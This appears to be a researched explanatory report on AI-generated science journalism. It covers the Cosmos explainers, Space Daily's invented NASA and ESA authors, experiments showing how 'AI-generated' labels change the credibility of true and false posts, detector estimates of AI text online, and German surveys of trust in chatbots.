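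Malone accepts that the Cosmos explainers contained mistakes but makes a broader case for AI. People can question a chatbot as they would a guide in a science museum, starting with "What is quantum entanglement?" and then asking for details. A tutoring program from Khan Academy, an online education organisation, asks students what they already know about gravity before explaining anything.

AI can also help people who would otherwise struggle to communicate science. Malone has cerebral palsy, which makes typing impractical, and uses an app that recognises non-standard speech. Duncan Yellowlees, who is dyslexic and trains researchers to communicate, dictates ideas that ChatGPT turns into a blog post. Malone thinks a wider range of voices would raise public trust in science. That's plausible, but the article gives no evidence for it.

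These examples do little to justify what Cosmos did. Malone and Yellowlees know what they want to say and use AI to put it into words, so they can tell at once if the result is wrong. At Cosmos, the model produced the content and people tried to catch its mistakes. Physics World itself has pledged not to publish new content generated purely by AI. Malone says using AI well requires careful prompts, fact-checking and openness about its use. Cosmos labelled the articles and had a fact-checking procedure but still published errors, so the quality of the checking matters as much as having a procedure.

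Most Australian newsrooms were more careful than Cosmos. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) interviewed 13 news editors and six product leads between August and November 2024. The interviewees' newsrooms preferred using AI to assist journalists over using it to automate production, and mostly tested it on work that audiences never saw.

### What became of the project

Cosmos promised to keep sharing its findings, but neither the magazine nor CSIRO seems to have published a final report. There is no public sign that the "brief" pause ended, or that anyone released the comparison of working times.

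In May 2025 CSIRO Publishing announced that it would stop producing Cosmos. Wilson da Silva (2025), one of the magazine's founders, reproduced the notice in *A new future for COSMOS Magazine*. The last print edition came out that June, and in October the publisher moved its science news to a new website, ConnectSci. CSIRO Publishing's *ConnectSci* (2025), which announced the move, praises the tradition that Cosmos started and doesn't mention the AI project. The explainers shouldn't be blamed for the closure, which CSIRO attributed to rising print costs and a general move away from print magazines. CSIRO had only ever committed to one year.

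### Did readers lose trust?

Ryan predicted that the inaccuracies would damage trust in the publication, and separately warned that "secrecy or subterfuge" destroys trust. The secrecy mainly affected staff and contributors, since readers could see a note about AI at the foot of the article. By contrast, the news site Space Daily published undisclosed AI articles that quoted invented experts.

Nobody appears to have measured readers' trust in Cosmos, or in scientists, before and after the explainers. The closest evidence is a readership figure. *CSIRO to shut Cosmos magazine after 20 years* (CSIRO Staff Association, 2025) reports that print readership fell by more than 12.4% from 2023 to 2024, to 110,000, while the rival Australian Geographic's grew. But the explainers appeared on the website, so many print readers may never have seen them, and in the same year the magazine lost most of its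 staff and nearly closed.

A survey could have done better by asking readers of Cosmos and of a similar magazine how much they trusted it, once before July 2024 and once after August:

effect = (Cosmos after − Cosmos before) − (other magazine after − other magazine before)

Suppose trust in Cosmos fell from 4.0 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, while trust in a comparison magazine fell from 3.9 to 3.8. Cosmos would probably have lost some trust anyway, so we subtract the comparison magazine's change to get an estimated effect of −0.4 − (−0.1) = −0.3. This estimate would still combine the effects of the label, the errors, the redundancies and the bad press. Isolating the label's effect would require a randomised experiment, like those researchers have since run with labels on science posts.

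## Space Daily's invented experts

The news site Space Daily presented AI-written articles as the work of experts who did not exist, whereas Cosmos told readers that AI had written its explainers. In September 2026 the technology site Futurism reported that Space Daily's new owner, Brown Brothers Media, had made up a NASA engineer and a European Space Agency (ESA) researcher as authors.

### Thirty years of space news

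Simon Mansfield founded Space Daily in 1995. *About SpaceDaily.com*, a page from before the sale, describes a free service for space industry professionals, researchers and students that carried stories from news agencies such as AFP. The site sold its own advertising and planned to accept only industry-related ads. It promised that any opinion articles would come from named people "with relevant biographies". It already used ChatGPT and an image generator, so the new owner did not introduce AI to the site.

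Justin Brown runs the company with two brothers, Lachlan and Brendan. He announced the purchase in 2026 in *Welcoming Space Daily and Scandinavia Standard to the Network*, where he promised "rigorous science journalism". Their network then had 12 publications and a team of 25.

### Dr. Chen and Dr. Whitfield

Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that two of Space Daily's authors do not exist. The profile of one, "Dr. Katherine Chen", described fifteen years of designing autonomous systems for deep space missions at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The other, "Dr. James Whitfield", was supposedly an aerospace medicine researcher at ESA. By the time of the report, the site was getting an estimated ten million page views a month.

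ESA told Futurism that Whitfield does not work there, "nor do our records indicate that he has ever worked here". NASA declined to comment. Its website doesn't mention a Katherine Chen, though many engineers never appear on their employer's website. Brown Brothers then admitted that its publications had used bylines that "did not identify real people" and that some of the biographies included false credentials, and said this was wrong.

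After Futurism started investigating, the company deleted vast numbers of articles and many of the fake authors, including Chen and Whitfield. The company says it stopped publishing under such bylines in May 2026, when it also began removing or correcting old articles and published new editorial standards. It's unclear whether Futurism's questions prompted these changes, because the investigation took months. Tangermann found the site was "still publishing complete nonsense" even after the deletions.

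### The new rules

Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines*, updated in May 2026, allow pen names for real team members but ban fabricated personas and false credentials. AI may help with research and drafting, but human editors must fact-check every article before publication. An article found to contain a substantive error must carry a visible, dated correction.

Mass deletion doesn't fit well with that last rule. Someone who read a false claim under Chen's name in April and went back in September might have found the page gone, with no correction to explain which part was wrong.

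The fact-checking rule also looks hard to keep. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), Futurism's main investigation of the company, reported that the network was publishing "many thousands of articles per month". If that meant 5,000 articles, and all 25 team members did nothing but fact-check, each would have to check 200 a month, or about ten every working day. By comparison, the press team at *Science* produces about five briefs a week.

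### How the articles make money

Brown Brothers buys publications with established reputations in fields such as space travel, parenting and business news, and fills them with AI-generated articles. Former insiders told Harrison Dupré and Christian that the company had fired a large proportion of its writers in 2024. Many of its writers had been gig workers in Vietnam, the Philippines and nearby countries, according to AV Club's *Read This*, a summary of the investigation. *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how the company acquired more sites as it automated more of the work. Maggie Ortlieb, who founded the vegan magazine VegOut and sold it to the company, complained that the magazine had become "just another AI-written content website".

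The company's guidelines say that most of its revenue comes from display advertising, meaning the ads that appear around an article. Such ads usually pay according to how often people see them:

revenue = (page views / 1,000) × revenue per 1,000 views

The company hasn't published its rates. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per thousand views, ten million views a month would bring in $50,000. An article that costs $300 to commission from a journalist would need 60,000 views to break even, while one that costs $1 to generate and post would need 200. A publisher with costs that low can afford to post thousands of articles that hardly anyone reads. It also has little reason to spend an hour checking each one, because checking would cost far more than writing.

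Buying an established title isn't very expensive either. Brown Brothers Media paid a six-figure sum for Silicon Canals, an 11-year-old Dutch site about technology startups. At the hypothetical rate, traffic like Space Daily's would earn $100,000 in two months, before costs.

In a 2025 press release, before it owned Space Daily, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network. AV Club reports that such traffic put the company ahead of the American broadcaster NPR and close to *The Washington Post*. Outsiders can't easily verify these numbers, and page views overstate the number of readers, since one person who opens five articles counts five times.

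### Why an old name helps

Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google, Futurism reported in a follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Articles from Space Daily and its sister sites often appeared at the top of the "For You" page in Google News. Many had long, emotionally manipulative headlines, and the network often published slight variations on the same story, which crowded out real journalism.

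Part of what a buyer gets with an old site is its links. Google built its search engine on PageRank, a method that scores a page or site by the number and importance of the others that link to it. In a common version, each site's score is:

score = (1 − d) / N + d × sum of (score of each linking site / number of sites it links to)

Here N is the number of sites on the web and d is usually 0.85. Suppose the web has a million sites, and a university with a score of 0.004 links to 20 of them, including a space news site. That one link adds 0.85 × 0.004 / 20 = 0.00017 to the news site's score. A new site with no links to it would score 0.15 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000015, less than a thousandth of that. The formula doesn't depend on who owns a site, so links people made to Mansfield's Space Daily over thirty years would still count after the sale. Google now uses many other signals, and nobody outside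 the company can tell how much each one helped Space Daily.

### Why a doctor's name helps

Google's advice to website owners stresses experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-E-A-T). *Google Updates Guidelines to Punish Sites That Use Fake Bylines* (Christian, 2026) reports that until recently Google told site owners they were probably "on a path to success" if they clearly indicated who had created their content. A detailed biography of an invented person meets that standard unless somebody checks. This was advice rather than a description of Google's ranking formula, so it doesn't show that Chen's biography moved any article up the results.

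Most readers cannot check a claim about spacecraft navigation, so they have to judge whether the author is likely to know. People tend to see scientists as competent and to trust government scientists more than those in private companies, so they are more inclined to believe a supposed NASA engineer than an anonymous content company.

Other publishers have also used invented authors. In 2023 *Sports Illustrated* removed articles whose authors had AI-generated portraits, according to PBS's *Sports Illustrated found publishing AI generated stories, photos and authors*. The magazine blamed a contractor, which had assured it that humans wrote and edited the articles. Publications can also quote experts that someone else invented. An art materials company's website had an AI-generated "expert in residence" whom Vice, Forbes and others quoted on psychology (Waugh, 2026, *Prominent art therapist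 quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*).

Google gave Futurism only a generic comment before the investigation came out. Afterwards it suppressed Brown Brothers' sites in Search and Google News, and by 30 September the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. A few days later, Christian reported that Google's guidelines now classify made-up names, false credentials and AI-generated headshots as "a form of deception" when they make content look like the work of human experts. The quick halt suggests that the business depended heavily on Google. The rule will be harder to enforce on sites that journalists haven't spent months investigating.

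### Was the science wrong?

Christian says the network often plagiarised real reporting, so an article with a fake author may well be accurate if its source was. Other articles relied on made-up personal experiences or were too sloppy to be useful. Tangermann calls Space Daily's articles misleading and badly sourced.

Similar sites have published more obvious nonsense. When Firefly Aerospace's Blue Ghost spacecraft landed on the Moon, a site called Science Magazine (not the journal *Science*) ran a fake picture of a version of the lander that doesn't exist. Futurism found the site's coverage in Google's Top Stories next to reports from CNN and Reuters. Columbia Journalism Review's *When the pink slime researchers become the pink slime* reports that the website of the Indian Defense Review, which was formerly a peer-reviewed journal about the Indian military, now publishes stories about scientists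 finding signs of Atlantis.

The best evidence on how often AI-generated articles contain errors comes from ordinary newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 100 articles that software had classified as AI-generated and 100 that it had classified as human-written. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quote or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. The articles covered all topics, so the rate for science could differ. Newspapers that use AI may also differ in other ways, such as having fewer editors, that would lead to more errors even without AI.

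### How much science news AI writes

Russell and colleagues also provide the best recent estimate of how common such articles are. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that recognises patterns typical of AI writing. Pangram classified 16.1% of science and technology articles and 11.7% of health articles as at least partly AI-generated, compared with 9.1% of all articles. The rate varied greatly by owner and reached 67.7% for science and technology articles at the newspaper group Boone Newsmedia.

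Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI. Its maker reports a false-positive rate of about 0.001% on news, and outside researchers found 0.08%. Some of the study's authors work for the maker, but the team also ran a check of its own on 5,029 opinion articles from before ChatGPT, of which Pangram wrongly flagged five, or 0.1%. How much AI writing Pangram misses matters more for the estimate:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

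If Pangram catches all AI writing and wrongly flags 0.1% of human articles, the true share for science and technology is 16.0%. If it catches 90%, the true share is (0.161 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 17.8%. Detectors can miss much more when AI only helped with the writing. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a detector flagged 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model.

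The newspaper figures have other weaknesses. In a test, a second detector, GPTZero, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, perhaps because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. A language model sorted the articles by topic, and people who re-sorted a sample agreed with it 77% of the time. The "science and technology" category also includes articles about new phones. For mixed articles, nobody can tell whether AI did the reporting or tidied up the grammar. Readers usually aren't told, since only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the team examined by hand disclosed any use of AI.

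The share has probably risen since. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of publicly accessible web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. They combined two detectors and corrected for the errors of both. They don't break the results down by topic, so the figure can't replace the one for science news.

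Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure for English-language pages. The Next Web (2026) reports that Pew found signs of AI authorship on roughly 10% of all pages in July 2026, but on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. Pew relied on one detector and did not correct its results as Visokay and colleagues did, which may explain part of the gap. Pew found AI text on about 9% of .com pages in early 2026 but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so people who get their science from universities and government agencies probably see less of it.

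Visokay and colleagues also found that sites with few important links pointing to them contain the most AI text. The share was 27.5% in the least connected group and 11.6% in the best connected. A site's standing on the web is therefore a rough guide to whether people wrote its articles, but it can become useless if a company buys an old site.

### Readers

Nobody appears to have measured what Space Daily's readers learned or believed, or whether its supposed experts made them trust the site more. Traffic figures don't measure this, because someone who taps a headline in Google News may close the page after ten seconds without looking at the byline. People are also poor at guessing whether AI wrote a text. The site's older audience of professionals may have spotted errors that a casual visitor would miss, or may have stopped visiting.

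Finding out that Chen was invented could also have made readers trust Space Daily less, or made them more suspicious of the next real NASA engineer who writes an article. An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to read the same article under a fake expert's name or a staff byline, then telling half of each group the truth. Studying what Space Daily told its readers will be harder, because researchers will have to look for the deleted articles in web archives, where a copy of Chen's profile still exists.

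## AI labels on science posts

Many governments and platforms now want publishers to label AI-written text, as Cosmos did. They hope the labels will make readers more careful and help them catch false claims. But when Lin and Zhang (2026) tested labels on health posts in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, they found that the labels made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible.

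### Eight posts and a red label

Lin and Zhang recruited 536 people in China through the survey platform Credamo between March and May 2024. They kept 433 after removing those who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. About half were aged 21 to 30, and 85% had at least a bachelor's degree.

The posts came from articles on an official Chinese website that debunks scientific rumours. To make a true post, GPT-4 rewrote a debunking article in the chatty style of Sina Weibo, a social media platform similar to X. To make a false one, it wrote a pseudo-scientific post based on the rumour, with instructions to include the kind of faulty logic found in real misinformation. Two researchers checked every post. The final set had four true and four false posts, half about food (such as its cancer risks and how to wash it) and half about preventing heart and eye disease.

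Every participant read all eight posts, and the survey software randomly assigned which ones carried a label. The label was a line of red text at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Since GPT-4 had written all the posts, the label was always correct. Participants knew that some posts contained errors, but not which. They rated each post's credibility from 1 (not at all reliable) to 5 (extremely reliable).

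The paper reports the results as a regression, which takes one condition as a baseline and lists what to add for the others. The baseline is a true post with a label, at 4.030. Removing the label adds 0.209, and making the post false adds 0.087. A post that is both false and unlabelled gets both additions and a further adjustment of −0.922:

false post without a label = 4.030 + 0.209 + 0.087 − 0.922 = 3.404

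| Average credibility, 1 to 5 | No label | AI label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 4.24 | 4.03 | −0.21 |
| False posts | 3.40 | 4.12 | +0.71 |
| True minus false | 0.84 | −0.09 | |

The participants' actual averages were probably up to 0.4 points lower, because the baseline sets topic, age, education and gender to zero. That doesn't change the differences between conditions.

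People could tell true posts from false ones to some extent without labels, but not with them. They rated labeled false posts slightly higher than labeled true ones, though chance could explain the difference. Labels raised ratings of false posts over three times as much as they lowered ratings of true ones. Lin and Zhang don't report standard deviations, but their standard errors suggest a standard deviation of about one point, which would make the increase roughly d = 0.7 and the decrease roughly d = 0.2.

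### The machine heuristic

Lin and Zhang had predicted the reverse for both kinds of post. They explain the boost for false posts with the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are objective and accurate. Someone who learns that a machine wrote a post may examine its facts less closely. For true posts, Lin and Zhang suggest that the label removes the impression that a human expert is accountable for the explanation. It may also remind readers of a stereotype of AI as competent but cold.

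Some older evidence supports the heuristic. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, describe a Dutch experiment in which journalists preferred news articles with a "human" label but other readers tended to prefer those with a "computer" label. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* points out that early studies of automated news mostly used subjects such as weather, earthquakes and finance, which leave little room for interpretation. People may reasonably trust a machine to report temperatures and still not want its advice about their heart. Lin and Zhang think optimism about technology in China strengthens the heuristic there, though they didn't compare countries.

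The label's effect varied with participants' attitudes to AI. After reading the posts, participants answered eight questions about their negative views of AI. For false posts about food, the label raised credibility by 1.05 points among people with average views, 1.42 points among people one standard deviation more positive about AI, and 0.69 points among people one standard deviation more negative. For true food posts, it lowered credibility by 0.31, 0.19 and 0.44 points in the same three groups. True posts about disease followed a similar pattern with smaller reductions, but attitudes did not significantly change the label's effect on false posts about disease.

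Lin and Zhang conclude that labels can make misinformation more credible even to people with strong negative attitudes, but their data don't really include such people. The average negativity score was 2.47 out of 5, so the "negative" group in their calculations scored 3.17, just above neutral.

How much people cared about the topic made a significant difference in only one of four tests, in which people more interested in disease prevention gave false posts a bigger boost.

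These results fit the machine heuristic, but the study didn't measure it. Participants answered one question about each post and weren't asked whether they thought AI was objective or whether they had read labelled posts less carefully. The explanation also requires the same red label to have had opposite effects on true and false posts. Readers didn't know which posts were false, so they must have noticed some other difference between them.

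### A simpler reading

That difference may be how believable the posts were. Before the experiment, Lin and Zhang tested 16 draft posts on 50 people and kept true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Anything that pushed ratings towards a value between those two groups would lower the ratings of true posts and raise those of false ones, even if it had nothing to do with truth.

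One way this could happen is that the label makes people rate AI posts in general, instead of the post in front of them:

rating with label = w × rating without label + (1 − w) × general view of AI posts

Here w is the weight a reader still gives to the post itself. If w is 0.5 and the reader's general view of AI posts is 4.1, ratings of true posts fall from 4.24 to 4.17 and ratings of false ones rise from 3.40 to 3.75. This would also explain the role of attitudes, since people who dislike AI have a lower general view of AI posts and would rate all labelled posts lower.

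The simplest version, in which unsure readers move their ratings to the midpoint of the scale, doesn't fit the data, because unlabelled false posts already scored 3 or more and the label raised their scores further. To fit, ratings would have to converge on a value near 4, and w would have to be about zero, because labelled true and false posts scored almost the same. It's hard to believe that one line of red text made people ignore what the posts said. The machine heuristic doesn't explain this well either, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment before acting on it.

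The design can't distinguish between these explanations, because the true posts among the eight were also the more believable ones. A better test would include false posts that sound right, such as "rinsing raw chicken makes it safer", and true posts that sound wrong, such as "frozen peas can have more vitamin C than fresh ones". If labels make falsehoods more credible and truths less so, ratings should rise for the chicken post and fall for the peas post. If labels pull ratings towards a common value, the opposite should happen.

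Eight posts is also a small number. Lin and Zhang found no significant sign that individual posts had affected the results, but they acknowledge that their check had little power with so few posts.

### A similar experiment with no effect

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment exactly. The closest comparison is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, which used the same survey platform in April 2024. It had 800 people in China each read an accurate and an inaccurate news item and an accurate and an inaccurate advertisement, all about health and food. Half saw a yellow warning symbol and the words "Content generated by AI" on all four texts, and the other half saw no labels.

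The labels made no significant difference to credibility. On a seven-point scale, accurate news averaged 5.69 with a label and 5.76 without, and inaccurate news averaged 4.59 with a label and 4.56 without. If labels had the effect that Lin and Zhang found, a study of this size should have detected it easily.

A weak version of the pattern appeared in people's stated willingness to share the texts. Labels slightly reduced it for accurate texts and slightly increased it for inaccurate news. The paper's text reports this interaction between labels and accuracy as significant but very small. One of its tables lists the same statistic under a different interaction, but the averages fit the text better.

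The two studies' results may differ because of how people encountered the labels. Lin and Zhang's participants alternated between posts with and without a red warning at the top, which made the label hard to miss and the posts easy to compare. In the other study, each person saw only one kind of post, and the label sat in the bottom left corner, where people may have overlooked it. The researchers didn't check whether participants had noticed it. They also recruited the labelled group first and the unlabelled group afterwards, which makes the study weaker than a randomised experiment, though it's hard to see how this could have hidden an effect of 0.7 points.

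### Labels that lower ratings of everything

Experiments in Britain and the United States mostly find that people rate text slightly lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it is true. In their first experiment, Altay and Gilardi showed 16 news headlines to nearly 2,000 Americans. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and ChatGPT had written some of each, with people writing the rest. Participants rated either how accurate the headlines were or how likely they would be to share them, on six-point scales. Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points when both measures were combined, and by 0.21 points for accuracy alone. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines.

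The AI label, rather than the text, made headlines less credible. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's versions of the headlines as more accurate than the human-written ones. Human-written headlines also lost credibility when Altay and Gilardi wrongly labelled them as AI-generated.

Some participants instead saw false headlines labelled as false. This label lowered ratings by 9.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the AI label, so people don't treat "AI-generated" as another word for "false". The AI labels had no measurable effect on unlabelled headlines or on trust in the news generally.

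Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment to find out what people think the label means. About 3,000 people in the United States and Britain read ten headlines, and some first read a definition of "AI-generated":

- The weak definition was that a journalist wrote the article and AI improved its style.
- The medium one was that a journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
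- The strong one was that AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings about as much with the strong definition as with no definition, but it had no significant effect with the weak and medium definitions. Readers who see a label without a definition therefore seem to assume that no human was involved. The note on the Cosmos explainers, which mentioned a human fact-checker, might have reduced trust less than the words "AI-generated" alone, although nobody tested this. Naming sources may also help. In an American study that Altay and Gilardi cite, an AI label reduced trust in news articles much less when readers could also see which sources the AI had used.

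Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a better sample than most label experiments, which rely on people who sign up for online surveys. They drew 3,861 British adults at random from postal addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC News page. Half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people slightly less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it.

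The penalty was about 0.08 points among the half of participants who first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 among the rest. When Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the penalty, the penalty may have shrunk since then, but a new survey is needed to check.

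### Posts about pigs

Unlike those studies, *When Machines Speak Science* (Lamm, Lamm and colleagues, 2025) used science posts. It surveyed 1,011 American adults in June 2024, each of whom read one Facebook post about one of two pig studies. One study tested a mat for moving dead pigs, which Lamm and colleagues treated as a controversial topic because it relates to animal welfare. The other was about what pig nutrition can teach people about obesity. ChatGPT wrote one version of each post from the study's abstract, and a university expert in science communication wrote the other. Animal scientists checked all the posts for accuracy.

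Participants rated the post, learned who had written it and rated it again. Lamm and colleagues call their measure "perceived transparency", but it includes whether the post seemed accurate, reliable and unbiased, so it's close to perceived credibility.

| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Before learning the author | After |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare, ChatGPT | 3.46 | 3.33 |
| Animal welfare, scientist | 3.54 | 3.72 |
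| Animal nutrition, ChatGPT | 3.02 | 2.92 |
| Animal nutrition, scientist | 3.38 | 3.61 |

Ratings fell when people learned that AI had written a post (d = 0.20 and 0.14) and rose by more when they learned that a scientist had (d = 0.29 and 0.43). Experiments that compare an AI label with a human one may therefore overstate the harm from the AI label, because part of the gap comes from the human label raising ratings. ChatGPT's nutrition post was rated well below the scientist's before anyone knew who had written it, which suggests that it wasn't as good.

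People who answer the same questions immediately before and after a revelation can also take the repetition as a hint that their answers should change. A control group that rated the post twice without learning anything new would have shown how much of the shift this caused. All the posts were accurate, so the study doesn't test Lin and Zhang's findings about false ones.

### Learning, trust and belief

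An AI label may reduce how much readers learn from a science post, as well as slightly lowering its credibility. In *The disclosure dilemma (2025)*, an experiment with 1,500 people, participants who knew from the start that AI had generated a public health message retained 17% less of its information. Perhaps people don't bother to remember something they only half believe, or the label distracts them. A summary that scores well in an unlabelled trial could therefore teach people less once a journal labels it as AI-generated.

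Telling people at the start that a message was AI-generated preserved the credibility of the institution behind it, but when people found out afterwards, their trust in the institution fell substantially. Readers hadn't suspected AI when nobody mentioned it. A health agency would therefore do best to say nothing if it cares only about the next message, but would do better to disclose if it expects someone to find out. The experiment tested professional-quality messages without obvious flaws, so the results may not apply to sloppy ones.

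According to *LLM or Human?*, 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations lost trust when they disclosed using AI, though they lost less among readers who view AI positively.

Labels seem to have less effect on what readers believe. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The label attributed the argument to AI for some participants and to a human expert for others. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that most people believed the labels, and that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points regardless of the label. This agrees with the British result on support for basic income. Neither study was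 about science, but they suggest that a less credible text is not necessarily less persuasive.

A 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, pooled 60 effects from experiments on AI-generated misinformation, drawn from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, content labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but the effects varied widely. Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), note in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that a badly designed label can do nothing or even backfire, and that nearly all the research comes from the United States and Western Europe. The boost for false posts in China is unusual, but there is too little research outside the West to call it a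 fluke.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, China and the European Union both require labels on AI-generated text, but they don't cover the same texts. China's rules took effect in September 2025, after Lin and Zhang had run their experiment. AI services must put a visible label on text they generate and a machine-readable one in the file's data. People who post such text must declare it. Platforms must check for the machine-readable label. If they find neither that label nor a declaration but detect other signs of AI, they must mark the post as suspected AI content. The red label in the experiment, which said that AI content had been "detected", most resembles this label for suspected content.

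The disclosure rules in the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026, as DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* notes, and the European Commission has published a code of practice on how to follow them. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty also doesn't cover private individuals who post in their free time.

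A university press office in the EU that has a model summarise the beetroot trial doesn't have to label the text if it checks the summary and takes responsibility for it. If most careful publishers use this exception, a visible label will tend to mean that nobody checked the text, and readers will have a good reason to trust it less. In China the label goes on both checked and unchecked text, so the same distrust would hurt careful publishers as much as careless ones.

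Neither system tells readers whether a post is true. A false health post that a person wrote needs no AI label in either place.

### A second label

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn about the harm it could do. Lin and Zhang propose using both kinds together, so a post could carry an AI label and a warning such as "This information has not been independently verified; please interpret with caution." They also suggest different labels for different levels of risk, with fuller ones for subjects like health, where readers have to judge explanations as well as facts.

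They didn't test either idea. It is hard to decide which posts should get the warning. If a platform puts it on every AI post, readers can't use it to tell true posts from false ones, and it may only lower the credibility of both. To be useful, the warning has to come off once somebody has verified a post, and verification takes the time and expertise that AI was supposed to save. Altay and Gilardi's "false" labels worked much better than their AI labels, but only because fact-checkers had already established which headlines were false.

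Prompting readers to think about accuracy is an easier option. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment with 1,393 people in which such a prompt encouraged them to check health misinformation and made them less willing to share it. For false AI-generated images, *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* reports that labelling had limited effects overall. Community notes, which are corrections written by other users, worked best for images about immigration, but not for images about climate change.

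In the IPIE's meta-analysis, the most reliable method was to inform people before they saw any misinformation. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe short explanations of how AI generates text and reminders that it makes mistakes. These lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The figures cover only false content, so they don't show whether the same advice would also make people doubt true posts.

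## Trust in chatbots as a source of science

Readers may not know that a post is AI-generated until they see a label, but people who ask ChatGPT a question already know that a machine will answer. In surveys, many people say they don't trust it, even though they chose to ask it.

### What Germans said in 2023

Wissenschaft im Dialog has surveyed the German public since 2014 for its *Wissenschaftsbarometer* (Science Barometer). In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, interviewers first asked about "programs such as ChatGPT". In *Trust in science, trust in ChatGPT?*, Schäfer, Kremer and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,037 people aged 14 and over.

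In interviews, 17% of respondents said they trusted such programs to reproduce scientific content, 36% were undecided and 46% said they did not trust them. (The paper's discussion section gives 13% for trust, but only 17% fits the other two figures.) By comparison, 56% trusted science and research in general and 13% did not. Among people aged 14 to 29, 46% trusted the programs, compared with 10% to 17% in the older age groups.

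About half of people liked the programs' ability to explain complicated science simply (53%) and to give examples and answer questions (50%). But between 62% and 66% worried about misinformation, unchecked sources and the lack of transparency about where the content came from. At least 15% must therefore have both liked the simple explanations and worried about the content.

Schäfer and colleagues found that people who trusted science more also tended to trust ChatGPT more. They used a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships between survey answers at once, and concluded that trust in science increases trust in AI but not the other way round. Surveying people only once can't really establish that direction, however, and the model fitted the data only moderately well. The correlation is still evidence against the idea that people turn to chatbots because they have given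 up on science.

### Use and trust in 2026

Far more people have used a chatbot since then. The latest Barometer, presented on 12 November 2026, surveyed 2,055 people and focused on health information. Resch-Esser (2026), in *„KI scheint vor allem die Rolle der Übersetzerin zu spielen“*, interviewed two members of the Barometer's team, who said that 25% of respondents used AI to find out about health. Ronzheimer (2026), in *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2026*, gives 28%, and four in ten for younger people. Neither explains the difference. Medical staff such as doctors and pharmacists were still the most common source, at 73%.

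AI use was much higher among people with a lot of formal education (40%) than among those with little (16%). Team member Miriam Nagels found this interesting because users valued AI for being easy to understand. The people who presumably need simple explanations most were the least likely to get them from AI.

The survey also covered people's reasons for using each source:

| Reason for using the source | AI | Doctors, pharmacists and other medical staff |
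|---|---|---|
| Easy to access | 67% | 30% |
| Easy to understand | 63% | 45% |
| Trustworthy | 6% | 41% |

These percentages must refer to the users of each source, because only about a quarter of the sample used AI at all. The 6% can't be compared with the 17% from 2023 to show that trust in AI has collapsed, because people said how much they trusted AI in 2023 but gave their reasons for using it in 2026. Someone can trust a chatbot fairly well and still use it mainly because it is always available. Similarly, the 41% for medical staff surely doesn't mean that most patients distrust their doctor. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Fragebogen Wissenschaftsbarometer 2025* (2025), the questionnaire for the previous year, contains a different question, about asking AI applications about scientific topics, so the three waves can't be used to show a trend.

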